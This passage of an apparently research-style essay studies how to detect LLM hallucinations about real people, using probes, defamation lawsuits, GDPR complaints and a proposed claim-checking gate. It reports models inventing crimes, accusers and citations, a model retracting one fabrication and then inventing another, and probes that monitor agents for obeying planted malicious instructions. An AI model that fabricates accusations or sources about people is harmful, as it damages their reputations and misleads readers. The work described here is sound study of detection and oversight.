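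O'Neill and colleagues steered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 using the probe's direction. Pushing strongly along it raised the share of summaries with hallucinations to 86%. Pushing the other way lowered the share to 35%, but 84% of the summaries then contained repetition. When the team ran the 9-billion-parameter model's probe on ordinary text, repetitive passages also scored lowest. The direction may therefore partly separate new material from repeated material, which would be a problem because a useful answer has to say something new.

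General-purpose models can make this comparison too, though some wrongly flag far too many faithful responses. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on human-labelled responses to supplied documents. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 98.7% of the unfaithful responses, but only 45% of the responses it flagged were unfaithful. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for the task caught 71.6%, and 85.9% of its flags were correct.

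Newer models can be much more precise. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested models on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers. Twenty of the reviews contained hallucinations, and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of them while wrongly flagging only 0.3% of the other reviews. A specially trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model caught all 20 but also flagged about 250 accurate reviews. Twenty cases are too few to settle which approach is better, but a strong model with the right source is a serious alternative to a probe, though someone would first have to find that source to check a detail like the mayor's motive.

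### When every invented name is legitimate

All of these detectors treat an unsupported detail as a mistake, but a short story is supposed to contain invented details. No published test appears to measure how often an entity probe flags requested fiction. Obeso and colleagues used factual questions and mathematics, and Prasad and colleagues used factual questions. O'Neill's test uses stories, but it treats each story as the source and counts only contradictions of it as errors.

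The probe's training gives some reason to expect many false alarms. It learned to give high scores to names that a web search couldn't confirm, and a search would confirm Second Lieutenant Andrew Chase-White only through discussions of Murdoch's novel. The probes also work on other models' text, which is another reason to expect false alarms, because it means they can respond to what a passage says without access to the state of the model that wrote it.

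But a probe might instead respond to something that occurs when a model presents a guess as fact, and which might be absent from an openly fictional story. Results on factual prompts can't distinguish between these possibilities. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends evaluating every detector on a dataset other than the one used to train or tune it, and a request for fiction is very different from a request for dates and citations. Obeso's team has released its code and data, so it would be easy to run the probe on the same invented paragraph twice, once after a request for a story and once after a factual question, and compare the scores.

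The nearest evidence comes from stories that explain scientific papers. *Hallucination or Creativity* inspected the output of several text-based detectors by hand. One story introduced a system called HERMES by comparing it to the Greek messenger god, and a detector flagged the comparison as a hallucination. It missed a real error in the same story, which expanded "FM" as "flash memory" instead of "foundation models". GPT-5.1, used as a judge, was more consistent but still flagged harmless additions because the source paper didn't mention them.

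The most stable method listed the people and organisations in the story and checked whether they also appeared in the paper. It caught invented researchers and did not flag metaphors, but it couldn't catch a false scientific claim. In a novel, it would flag every character. The study shows how these detectors fail but gives no false-alarm rates.

Suppressing invention everywhere is also undesirable, and it is unnecessary. Yu and colleagues trained a small model on both source-based tasks and creative writing, and withheld the reward for good writing whenever their detector found unsupported content. On questions about supplied documents, the hallucination rate fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, as judged by that same detector, while the model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark rose from 17% to 28%. However, the training prompts came from separate collections for each kind of task, and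 a live conversation has no labels showing which kind of task is under way.

A detector of invention therefore needs a detector of frame beside it, and the frame detector should not judge by how story-like the answer is. If it did, then when the model slid from reporting into inventing a scene, the frame detector would classify the answer as fiction, and the system would ignore the invented details just when they did harm.

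A monitor has to judge from the user's request whether a reply is meant as fact or fiction. A language model can make this judgment by reading the conversation. *AI Fiction in the Wild* showed a model the first three exchanges and asked it whether the user had requested fiction. A monitor would have to repeat the check at every turn, because a user who asked for a story may later ask a factual question, such as why the mayor resigned.

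## When does a story about a real person count as a factual claim?

In the United States, someone can sue for defamation over a false statement that damages their reputation. Most of these cases depend on whether a reasonable reader would take the words as fact, whether the publisher was at fault, and whether the words caused harm.

Asking what a reader would have understood suits language models better than Searle's test for fiction, which depends on the author's intent, because a court can apply it without deciding whether a chatbot intends anything. In Georgia, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), readers must be able to understand the statement as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff or actual events" involving the plaintiff. This is close to asking whether the text is framed as fact or as a story.

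To show fault, a private person usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", the legal term for knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. When the publisher is a company, the plaintiff must trace that state of mind to the people responsible for the publication, as Judge Adams (2026) explains in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. A truth probe showing that a model represented its own statement as false would therefore probably not be enough to prove actual malice.

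The rules on harm vary by state. Delaware doesn't require proof of financial loss for some kinds of accusation. Tennessee doesn't presume harm, but it accepts evidence of emotional distress or lost standing in the community.

### Walters v. OpenAI: a false summary that its reader didn't believe

OpenAI won the first of these cases to reach a judgment. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. AEI, an American think tank, recounts that ChatGPT first responded that it couldn't open the link Riehl had given it. After two more attempts, it output a summary in which the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. When Riehl asked for news reports, ChatGPT responded that its knowledge cutoff was September 2021, before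 the lawsuit was filed.

Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and the ABA Journal notes that he never published it. Walters sued anyway. Judge Tracie Cason first let the case continue, then granted summary judgment to OpenAI on May 19, 2025, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial.

Cason gave three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, Walters had not shown negligence or actual malice, and he had conceded that he suffered no actual damages. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes these reasons at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025).

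Disclaimers mattered to the result, but Riehl also had much stronger warnings than a general notice. He knew from experience that ChatGPT produced made-up answers, and it had just replied that it couldn't read the document. Someone who asks a simple question and gets a fluent answer has neither of these warnings. Goldman points out that if disclaimers alone defeated a claim, nobody could win a lawsuit over a hallucination.

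The ruling on negligence could matter more for detectors. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make mistakes. Cason rejected this because it would make a developer liable no matter how careful it was, and she noted that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. A later plaintiff might offer as evidence a working detector that the developer chose not to use. Goldman expects similar arguments about whether a company should have adopted new methods that work better than the industry's usual ones.

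ChatGPT's false summary presented an invented accusation in the language of a legal document, without scenes or dialogue, so a detector of narrative prose would probably have missed it.

### Starbuck v. Google: accusers, scenes and sources

The outputs in *Starbuck v. Google* are much closer to storytelling. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 outputs from that August to October. In his *Complaint*, Starbuck (2025) alleges that Google's Gemma and Gemini models repeatedly generated accusations against him for crimes that never happened.

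By his account, one output contained the claim that he had shot a man in the leg in a Nashville parking lot, along with the date, the victim's name, the type of gun, a quarrel over a parking space and a guilty plea. Other outputs attributed specific accusations against him to named women who don't exist. When users asked for sources, the models allegedly cited made-up articles, some credited to real journalists. In its motion to dismiss the case, Google did not argue that any of the 22 statements was true.

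Starbuck also alleges that Gemma withdrew one accusation, said it was made up, and then gave a different false account of what the same invented women had said. This resembles the chakra conversation that Lampinen and colleagues studied, in which a retraction only partly restored the model's factuality readings.

The complaint mostly quotes the false statements without the surrounding conversations, so it is unclear whether these outputs began as accurate reports. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports Google's defence that Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to produce hallucinations and hadn't named anyone who was misled. If he did misuse them, his requests might have invited the stories. Starbuck answers that other people saw similar claims. He describes a woman who asked him about assault allegations after a member of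 her mothers' group pulled up an AI-written biography of him.

On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, a Delaware judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, so she did not decide whether the allegations are true. She also did not decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can.

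Adams also postponed deciding whether Google's disclaimers mattered, because she had no evidence of what they said or who saw them. She distinguished the Georgia case because Cason had ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence. Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, which removes one of the arguments that helped OpenAI.

Starbuck's strongest argument for actual malice may be that he had warned Google. His lawyers wrote to the company on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. Adams did not know exactly what the letters said, but she accepted that they might show that the people responsible knew about the problem and did nothing. She added that invented sources can also support a finding of actual malice.

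Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. According to the complaint, Gemini produced statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage him. Adams called the theory of deliberate design "sensational" but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. A language model normally has no access to usage records, so the exact number of users may well be another invented detail. A model is also likely to produce a confession when a user accuses it of lying.

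Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the claims as about Bard, an older Google chatbot, but Bard's 2023 statements are only background in the ruling, as possible evidence that Google knew of the problem. Starbuck had also sued Meta over a false statement by its chatbot but later dropped that case.

### Keene and Wolf River: short false statements

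The two other American cases concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Neither involves much of a story.

James Keene is an author whose work as a prison informant became the television series *Black Bird*. *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (Mealey's, 2025) reports his allegation that an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence for several murders. The series is about Keene's attempt to get a confession from a prisoner who was serving a life sentence, so the overview may have mistakenly attributed that prisoner's sentence to Keene.

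In Keene's defamation suit, Google replied in January 2026 that ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). The federal court in Chicago let part of the case proceed in September. The legal blog Bot Mutiny reports in *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) that the judge treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact, and that Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14.

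Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025, alleging that an AI Overview included the false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. According to the complaint, the overview cited several web pages, but none contained the claim. The company also says customers cancelled contracts, including one worth $150,000, because of the overview.

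The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes this case as much stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of financial loss. But no court has yet ruled on the substance. On January 9, 2026, a federal judge returned the case to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

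| Case | What the output was like | Did a disclaimer matter? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | A false summary of a lawsuit, without scenes | Yes, along with other warnings | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Allegedly, detailed stories with named accusers and invented articles | Not yet decided | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google* | Allegedly, short false statements about crimes and a prison sentence | Disputed | Allowed in part, September 2026 |
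| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Allegedly, a short false claim with citations that didn't support it | Not yet decided | Returned to state court, January 2026 |

Only one of the four lawsuits involved output that clearly read like a story, so a system that looked only for storytelling would probably miss many of the statements that lead people to sue. However, four lawsuits are not a representative sample of the false claims that models make.

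Starbuck's complaint describes citations to articles that don't exist, while Wolf River's describes citations to real pages that don't contain the claim. Checking that a link works would catch many of the invented articles but none of the citations Wolf River describes.

### European courts and the duty of accuracy

A German court has taken a stricter view of AI Overviews. When people searched for a Munich publisher or its subsidiary together with the word "scam", Google's summary said the company "is known for dubious business practices" and listed subscription traps and poor customer service. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* explains that the software had confused the publishers with other companies.

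In a preliminary ruling in 2026, the Munich court held Google responsible for the summary and ordered it to remove the statements. Google had argued that the law protects search engines when they list other people's content (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026) and that most users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly, but neither argument succeeded. PC Gamer's *Google claims most users know information generated with AI should not be* quotes the court as describing an AI-generated statement as "the result of an algorithm" and not the expression of a conviction someone has acquired. That reasoning gives the statement less protection as free speech.

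A person can also challenge a false statement about them under European data protection law, whether or not it harms their reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that processes personal data to keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. A wrong birthday can break this rule, and the person affected doesn't have to show that a reader believed it.

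The privacy group noyb used this rule in a March 2025 complaint to Norway's data protection authority. A Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied with an invented story in which he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Checking some details in an answer, such as these, can create false confidence in the rest.

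By the time noyb complained, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to search the web for information about people, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model, and that a notice saying ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't remove the duty of accuracy. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust the model and pay a fine. An earlier noyb complaint, about a public figure's date of birth, had gone from Austria's regulator to Ireland's and was still pending there when noyb filed Holmen's complaint.

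The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose of the processing, but it also requires countries to make exceptions for literary and artistic expression where necessary. The duty of accuracy therefore doesn't make every novel about a living person unlawful. For the same reasons, a requested story and an answer about someone's life may need different treatment even when they contain the same sentence.

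### What developers' rules allow

Anthropic takes a similar approach in *Claude's Constitution*, which distinguishes sincere from performative assertions. Claude's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true, but not to performative ones, which both Claude and the user know aren't direct expressions of Claude's own view. By this standard, the mayor's invented confession is a sincere assertion when a model gives it in answer to a factual question, even though it reads like fiction.

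However, the distinction deals with honesty between Claude and its user, and the person in the story is neither. Claude and a user may both know that a story about a real mayor is invented, but the user can still post it online as news. Usage policies address this by restricting what users may do. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit defamation and using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Anthropic's usage policy likewise prohibits deceptive or misleading content about people. Neither company bans fiction or satire about real people outright.

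OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, models should by default avoid misleading users, whether with false statements or with true ones chosen to give a false impression. Such rules are easiest to apply to deliberate deception. A model that slides into a story may not represent the claim as false, and a user who asked an ordinary question has broken no policy.

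### Four kinds of story about the same mayor

Suppose Ilse Varnholt were a real mayor. A gate, the check that decides whether to show a claim about her, would have to treat the following four cases differently.

A user asks for a news item, labelled as satire, in which Varnholt sells the harbour to a family of whales. No reasonable reader would believe it. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled against a preacher who had sued over a parody advertisement, after a jury found that readers could not reasonably take it as describing actual facts. Georgia's test uses almost the same words. The label offers less protection if the item contains a believable accusation, such as that Varnholt took a bribe from a named builder, because readers may take that part seriously.

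**Historical fiction.** A user asks for a novel set in Port Ansley during the harbour dispute. Readers expect invented dialogue, but they may also expect the background to be accurate. The Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* has an invented heroine, but it includes a line that the real chess champion Nona Gaprindashvili had never faced men. She had played many, and she sued. In 2022, a federal judge refused to dismiss her claim, rejecting the argument that a work of fiction couldn't defame her, and the parties later settled. For a novel about Varnholt, a gate would need to check for specific claims that readers could take as background fact. American law generally doesn't allow defamation claims on behalf of people who were already dead when the statement was made, so a novel about Napoleon carries much less legal risk.

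A story written on request can later be quoted as fact. For example, the user might copy the mayor's confession into a post without mentioning that it came from a story. Readers of the post never saw the request, so they have no reason to treat the confession as fiction. A model can make the same mistake if it later repeats the confession in answer to a factual question, so a gate has to check at every turn whether the text is presented as fiction or fact.

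The user asks only why Varnholt resigned and doesn't request a story, but the answer moves from her failed harbour plan to the invented confession. Riehl had several specific reasons to doubt ChatGPT's summary, while this user has at most a general notice that AI can make mistakes. A reasonable reader could easily take the confession as fact.

Varnholt might still lose in an American court. As a mayor, she would probably have to prove actual malice, and it would be hard to show that anyone at the company knew about the false claim before she complained. The developer could owe her nothing even if her neighbours believed the confession. A developer that wants to prevent this harm therefore needs a stricter standard than the one American courts would apply.

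## How would a check on claims about real people work?

No developer appears to have published a check for claims about living people, so the design below is a proposal. Researchers have tested most of its parts separately, but apparently nobody has tested them together.

### From a sentence to a decision

The check first splits an answer into separate claims and selects those about living people. Existing software finds names easily. Descriptions are harder to find, but one like "the only pharmacist in Port Ansley" identifies someone as surely as a name does. The limit to living people follows American defamation law, and a developer could extend the check to people who died recently.

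Next, a language model reads the conversation at every turn and judges whether the user asked for fact or fiction. It should ignore how story-like the answer is, so the story features that Liu and colleagues found would not suit this step.

The gate then estimates doubt, the probability that nothing supports the claim. An entity probe can provide a first estimate for names, dates and places, but it can assess little in a motive or a quotation. The gate could therefore also prompt the model with the underlying question several times, each in a separate prompt. If the model gives a different motive each time, doubt should rise. A developer would have to check what share of claims with a given raw score lack support, because a score of 0.3 doesn't necessarily mean a 30% chance.

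Harm gets a score too: 1 for a routine detail such as a date in office, 3 for something private or embarrassing, and 10 for an accusation of crime, corruption or abuse. Multiplying doubt by this score gives a rough expected harm from showing the claim unchecked. If the result reaches 0.5, the value set here for the burden of a look-up, the gate searches for a source.

```
for each claim c about a living person:
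    if the user asked for fiction and readers would expect c to be invented:
        show c, marked as fiction
    else if doubt(c) × harm(c) < 0.5:
        show c
    else look up c:
        a source about the same person supports c   → show c with the source
        a source contradicts c                      → rewrite c to match the source
        no source found, and harm(c) = 1            → label c as unconfirmed
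        no source found, and harm(c) > 1            → withhold c
```

With these numbers, the check looks up a routine detail only when doubt reaches 0.5, but it looks up an accusation of corruption when doubt reaches just 0.05. It therefore checks almost every serious accusation against a source.

Suppose a user asks why Ilse Varnholt resigned. The model gives the same five sentences as before, then adds a sixth about her successor. All the scores are invented.

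| Claim | Doubt | Harm | Product | Look-up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She became mayor in 2018 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | Not needed | Show |
| 2. She resigned a week after the council rejected her plan | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | Not needed | Show |
| 3. She had promised the contract to a friend | 0.20 | 10 | 2.0 | Finds nothing | Withhold |
| 4. She sat in the dark office, turning the key over | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | Finds nothing | Label |
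| 5. She told her deputy "I sold this town" | 0.40 | 10 | 4.0 | Finds nothing | Withhold |
| 6. Her deputy replaced her in May 2023 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | The town's website gives April | Rewrite |

A rule based on doubt alone would have done badly here. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have let through the promised contract and the confession and stopped only the harmless scene and the wrong month.

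The label on the fourth claim is a poor outcome, because a made-up scene with a warning attached is no use to someone who asked a factual question. It would be better for the gate to act on each sentence before the model writes the next. If the gate replaced the third sentence with a statement that no source gives her reasons, the model might never write the scene or the confession. Much of the reduction in hallucinations that Prasad and colleagues achieved came from inserting repairs into the answer this way. But users would have to wait for each look-up.

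The rewrite has to take its facts from the source. Changing the model's activations, known as steering, is not a substitute, since Roy and colleagues corrected no wrong answers that way.

| Part of the gate | Closest test so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the frame | A language model identified requests for fiction in real conversations | Repeating the judgement at every turn |
| Estimating doubt | Entity probes on long factual answers | Motives and quotations |
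| Looking up claims | Claude with web search, on errors planted in Wikipedia passages | Little-known people |
| Scoring harm | None found | Everything, including who sets the scale |
| Rewriting | Repairs to flagged claims in factual answers | Answers that have turned into stories |

### Why most alarms could be false

Invented claims are probably a minority of what a model writes about people, and their rarity limits what any detector can do. As an illustration, suppose a model makes 20,000 claims about people and invents 1,000 of them. A detector that catches 80% of invented claims, with false alarms on 5% of the rest, flags

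0.80 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 19,000 = 800 + 950 = 1,750 claims

Only 46% of the flagged claims are invented. If the model improves and invents only 200 claims, that share falls to about 14%, even though the detector is as good as before.

| Detector | Invented claims in 20,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, 5% false alarms | 1,000 | 800 | 950 | 46% |
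| Catches 80%, 5% false alarms | 200 | 160 | 990 | 14% |
| Catches 72%, 10% false alarms | 1,000 | 720 | 1,900 | 27% |
| Catches 72%, 10% false alarms | 200 | 144 | 1,980 | 7% |

The last two rows use the rates that Obeso and colleagues measured for their best probe on long answers, and the first two rows are optimistic by comparison. The measured rates are for entities, and a probe would probably do worse on whole claims.

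Users see answers, not single claims, and false alarms add up within an answer. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the chance of at least one false alarm among n harmless items, if each has the same false-alarm rate p and the errors are independent:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a check wrongly flags 5% of accurate claims and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% in an answer with ten accurate claims and 64% in one with twenty. Errors within an answer probably aren't independent, and without that assumption the chance for ten claims could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A developer therefore has to measure false alarms per answer as well as per claim.

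Developers also need to test the threshold they will actually use, because a probe with a good AUROC can still perform badly at that threshold. Gao tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will carry out malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. One had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion. In two of the monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19–20% on new data.

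### Following a cheap check with a costlier one

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. The web search that Obeso and colleagues used to label their data is close to what the gate needs. The table applies the search's measured rates (80.6% of errors caught, 15.8% false alarms) to the example with 1,000 invented claims, on the assumption that the two checks' mistakes are unrelated.

| Method | Look-ups | Invented claims caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
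|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 0 | 800 | 950 | 46% |
| Look-up only | 20,000 | 806 | 3,002 | 21% |
| Look-up after a flag | 1,750 | 645 | 150 | 81% |

The combination is much more precise than either check alone and needs less than a tenth of the searches, but it misses 355 invented claims, compared with 194 for look-ups alone. The gate has a low threshold for sending harmful claims to the second check, so most of the claims that skip it should be routine details.

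A developer could set the first check to flag more claims, so that it misses fewer invented ones. If it caught 95% of invented claims and wrongly flagged 20% of true ones, the two checks together would catch 766 invented claims, but false alarms after the look-up would rise from 150 to 600. The change makes sense only if the look-up is accurate enough to clear most of the extra true claims that the first check flags.

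The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the probe and the search make unrelated mistakes. The probe may score a true fact about a small-town mayor as doubtful because the fact was rare in training, and the search may miss it for the same reason.

### Staged checks in deployed systems

Google and Anthropic have both published details of such staged systems. These systems check for dangerous requests or answers, not false claims, but they show that activation probes can run on a large service with little computation.

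In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed probes that now run in versions of Gemini available to users. In their staged design, the probe clears prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high ones, and a separate language model judges the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to that model gave a lower error rate than using either alone, at around one fiftieth of the model's cost. The margins of error were wide.

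When Google's team chose its thresholds, it gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are very rare. It gave much less weight to false alarms on harmless security questions, such as how a famous data breach happened. For claims about people, the equivalent hard cases are true reports of crimes. A developer should probably give false alarms on these reports more weight than Google gave to those on security questions, because a gate that often withheld them would protect powerful people from accurate reporting.

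Their tests also showed that a probe can miss a short passage in a long text. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. The probe the team selected, which takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest, missed 3%. An invented sentence in a long biography presents a similar problem, so a gate should score short stretches of text separately.

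Anthropic's system also covers the model's answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that monitors every exchange while Claude writes, looking for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A high score sends the exchange to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

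During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated, so the probe would have refused far too many harmless requests if it had acted alone. The system used about 40 times less computation than an earlier version that ran a large classifier on every exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the added computation was roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0's traffic.

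Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This supports pairing a probe with a different kind of check. But their second stage uses only the conversation, while a check on facts usually requires a search, which is slower and can return the wrong page.

Ordinary differences in computing conditions seem less of a concern than further training of the model. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes and found that those applied to a fixed prompt still worked when batch size and numerical precision changed. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, training the model on false facts raised the scores of invented names but barely changed those of real ones, so a developer who checked only for false alarms on real people would miss the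 problem.

### Where the gate would fail

When people share a name, a check can miss a false claim about one of them because each fact in it is true of somebody. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI Overview that, he alleges, falsely listed convictions for sexual assault and other offences. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, reports that a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts after seeing the summary and later apologised. According to Gadget Review, the software had confused him with a convicted man who shared his surname. Forrester (2026) calls this kind of error entity conflation in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*.

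A search for "MacIsaac" and "convicted" might have found a reliable page about the other man, so the decision rule requires a source about the same person. The look-up should match details such as age, occupation and home town as well as the name, and treat the claim as unsupported if these details conflict.

Private people leave few public records, so a search will often find nothing about a claim, whether it is true or false. Withholding a harmful claim is probably right in that case, because the public has less need to know it and the person can do little to correct it. One correct detail shouldn't reduce doubt about another, as the Holmen case illustrates. The search can also invade privacy, since it may send an outside search company a person's name alongside an accusation that a model invented.

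True but obscure facts will cause many of the false alarms. In Tuomi's test of mountains, Everest had an entropy of only 1.23, while the less famous Mount Cook scored almost as high as the invented Silverhorn. A threshold strict enough to flag Silverhorn could easily flag Mount Cook too. The proposed gate therefore never withholds a claim because of doubt alone. Even so, its labels would fall mostly on claims about people with little coverage online, such as local officials. Gao points out that limiting the average false-alarm rate doesn't limit the rate for each group.

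A biography written as a narrative should pass if its scenes have sources, because the decision rule doesn't consider how much the text reads like a story. But a scene's source may be a printed book or an interview that the search can't reach. The gate would then label a true scene if it was harmless and withhold it if it was damaging. When the model works from a supplied book, the gate can avoid this problem by comparing each scene with the book.

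A search can also later find an unlabelled copy of a requested fictional story about Varnholt and count it as evidence for the confession. People can plant such material deliberately. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to pass himself off as an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. A look-up for a serious claim should therefore require a source with a known publisher or two independent sources, with copies of the same post counted as one.

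Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations, so they would have to probe an open model instead. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models worked better, and that every probe did worse on text from larger models. They suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise a larger one's correct statements. Using a small open model to check a leading closed one would have both disadvantages. Outsiders could still build most of the gate, because the steps for frame, harm and look-up need only the text.

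### Would retrieval with citations be enough?

One could reasonably argue that internal detectors are unnecessary because the model should just search for sources and cite them. Retrieval fixes some serious errors, such as ChatGPT's answer about Holmen. It also gives readers a source they can check, rather than only a number from a probe.

However, the cited page may not support the claim, as Wolf River alleged. Bot Mutiny reports a similar allegation from James Keene, that an AI Overview attributed his supposed life sentence to Wikipedia although the article didn't mention one. His amended complaint alleges that false statements continued until at least late September 2026, long after he told Google about them. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) also mentions a study that found AI Overviews included facts their cited sources didn't support.

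These failures are a reason to check citations, which doesn't require access to activations. A developer can use a language model to check whether the cited page supports the sentence. The developer could also keep a record of claims that people have disputed and trigger a look-up whenever the model repeats one. A check this simple might have been enough in Keene's case.

The argument for an internal detector is that it reduces search costs and false alarms. Obeso and colleagues note that checking everything is expensive because a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches. Even if searches were free, the look-up in the earlier illustration would wrongly flag 3,002 claims by itself, compared with 150 when it followed the first check. A much more accurate look-up would weaken this argument. The argument is already weak for accusations of crime or abuse, because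 the gate should look up nearly all of them whatever the probe's score.

### A test set for the gate

Testing this design requires examples in which frame, truth, narrativity and type of person vary independently. Otherwise a detector could score well just by recognising vivid prose or famous names.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Frame | A factual question, or a request for fiction |
| Truth | True, or false |
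| Narrativity | Plain, or story-like |
| Person | Famous, a local official, private, or sharing a name with someone else |

These values give 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations. Each claim should appear in plain and story-like versions of similar length, after both kinds of request. True and false claims should follow the same request, as in von Klinski and colleagues' harder persona test. Human raters could score the versions on the scale used for NarraDetect to confirm that the story-like ones differ from the plain ones.

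Gao's analysis gives a minimum size. To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5%, a developer needs at least

log(0.05) / log(0.95) ≈ 58.4, or 59 independent harmless cases

If the true alarm rate were above 5%, the chance of 59 cases in a row without an alarm would be less than 5%. Ten claims about one mayor don't count as ten independent cases. With 60 people per combination for setting thresholds and another 60 for testing them, the set would have 3,840 items.

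A public test set full of false accusations against real people would itself be defamatory, so serious accusations should concern invented people. A closed archive of invented news reports would support some of these claims and contradict others. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to name the invented people. It generates names from the statistics of real ones and removes any that match something existing, though it can't guarantee that a model never saw the remaining names in training. Harmless false details could concern real volunteers. The real people in the set should range from famous to obscure, as Nutter and colleagues wanted for fictional characters.

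| Measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Invented claims caught at 1% and 5% false alarms | Whether the detector works at a usable threshold |
| Answers with at least one false alarm | How often users would meet a needless warning |
| True claims labelled or withheld, for each type of person | Whether obscure people bear most of the errors |
| Sentences between the first invention and the first alarm | Whether the gate acts before the story develops |
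| Requested stories that the gate alters | How much it interferes with fiction |
| Look-ups and added seconds per answer | What the gate costs to run |
| Harmful false claims still shown per 1,000 answers | How much of the problem remains |

AUROC can accompany these figures but shouldn't replace them. The results should also include the worst of the 32 combinations, since an average could hide a complete failure on claims about private people.

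A second set should contain answers in which models slid into storytelling without being told to invent anything, with people marking the first unsupported claim in each. This would avoid the traces of instruction that Marín found in falsehoods written on request. This set would be smaller and less balanced, and finding examples would require asking many ordinary questions about little-known people. A check that passed on the first set but failed on the second would not be ready to use.
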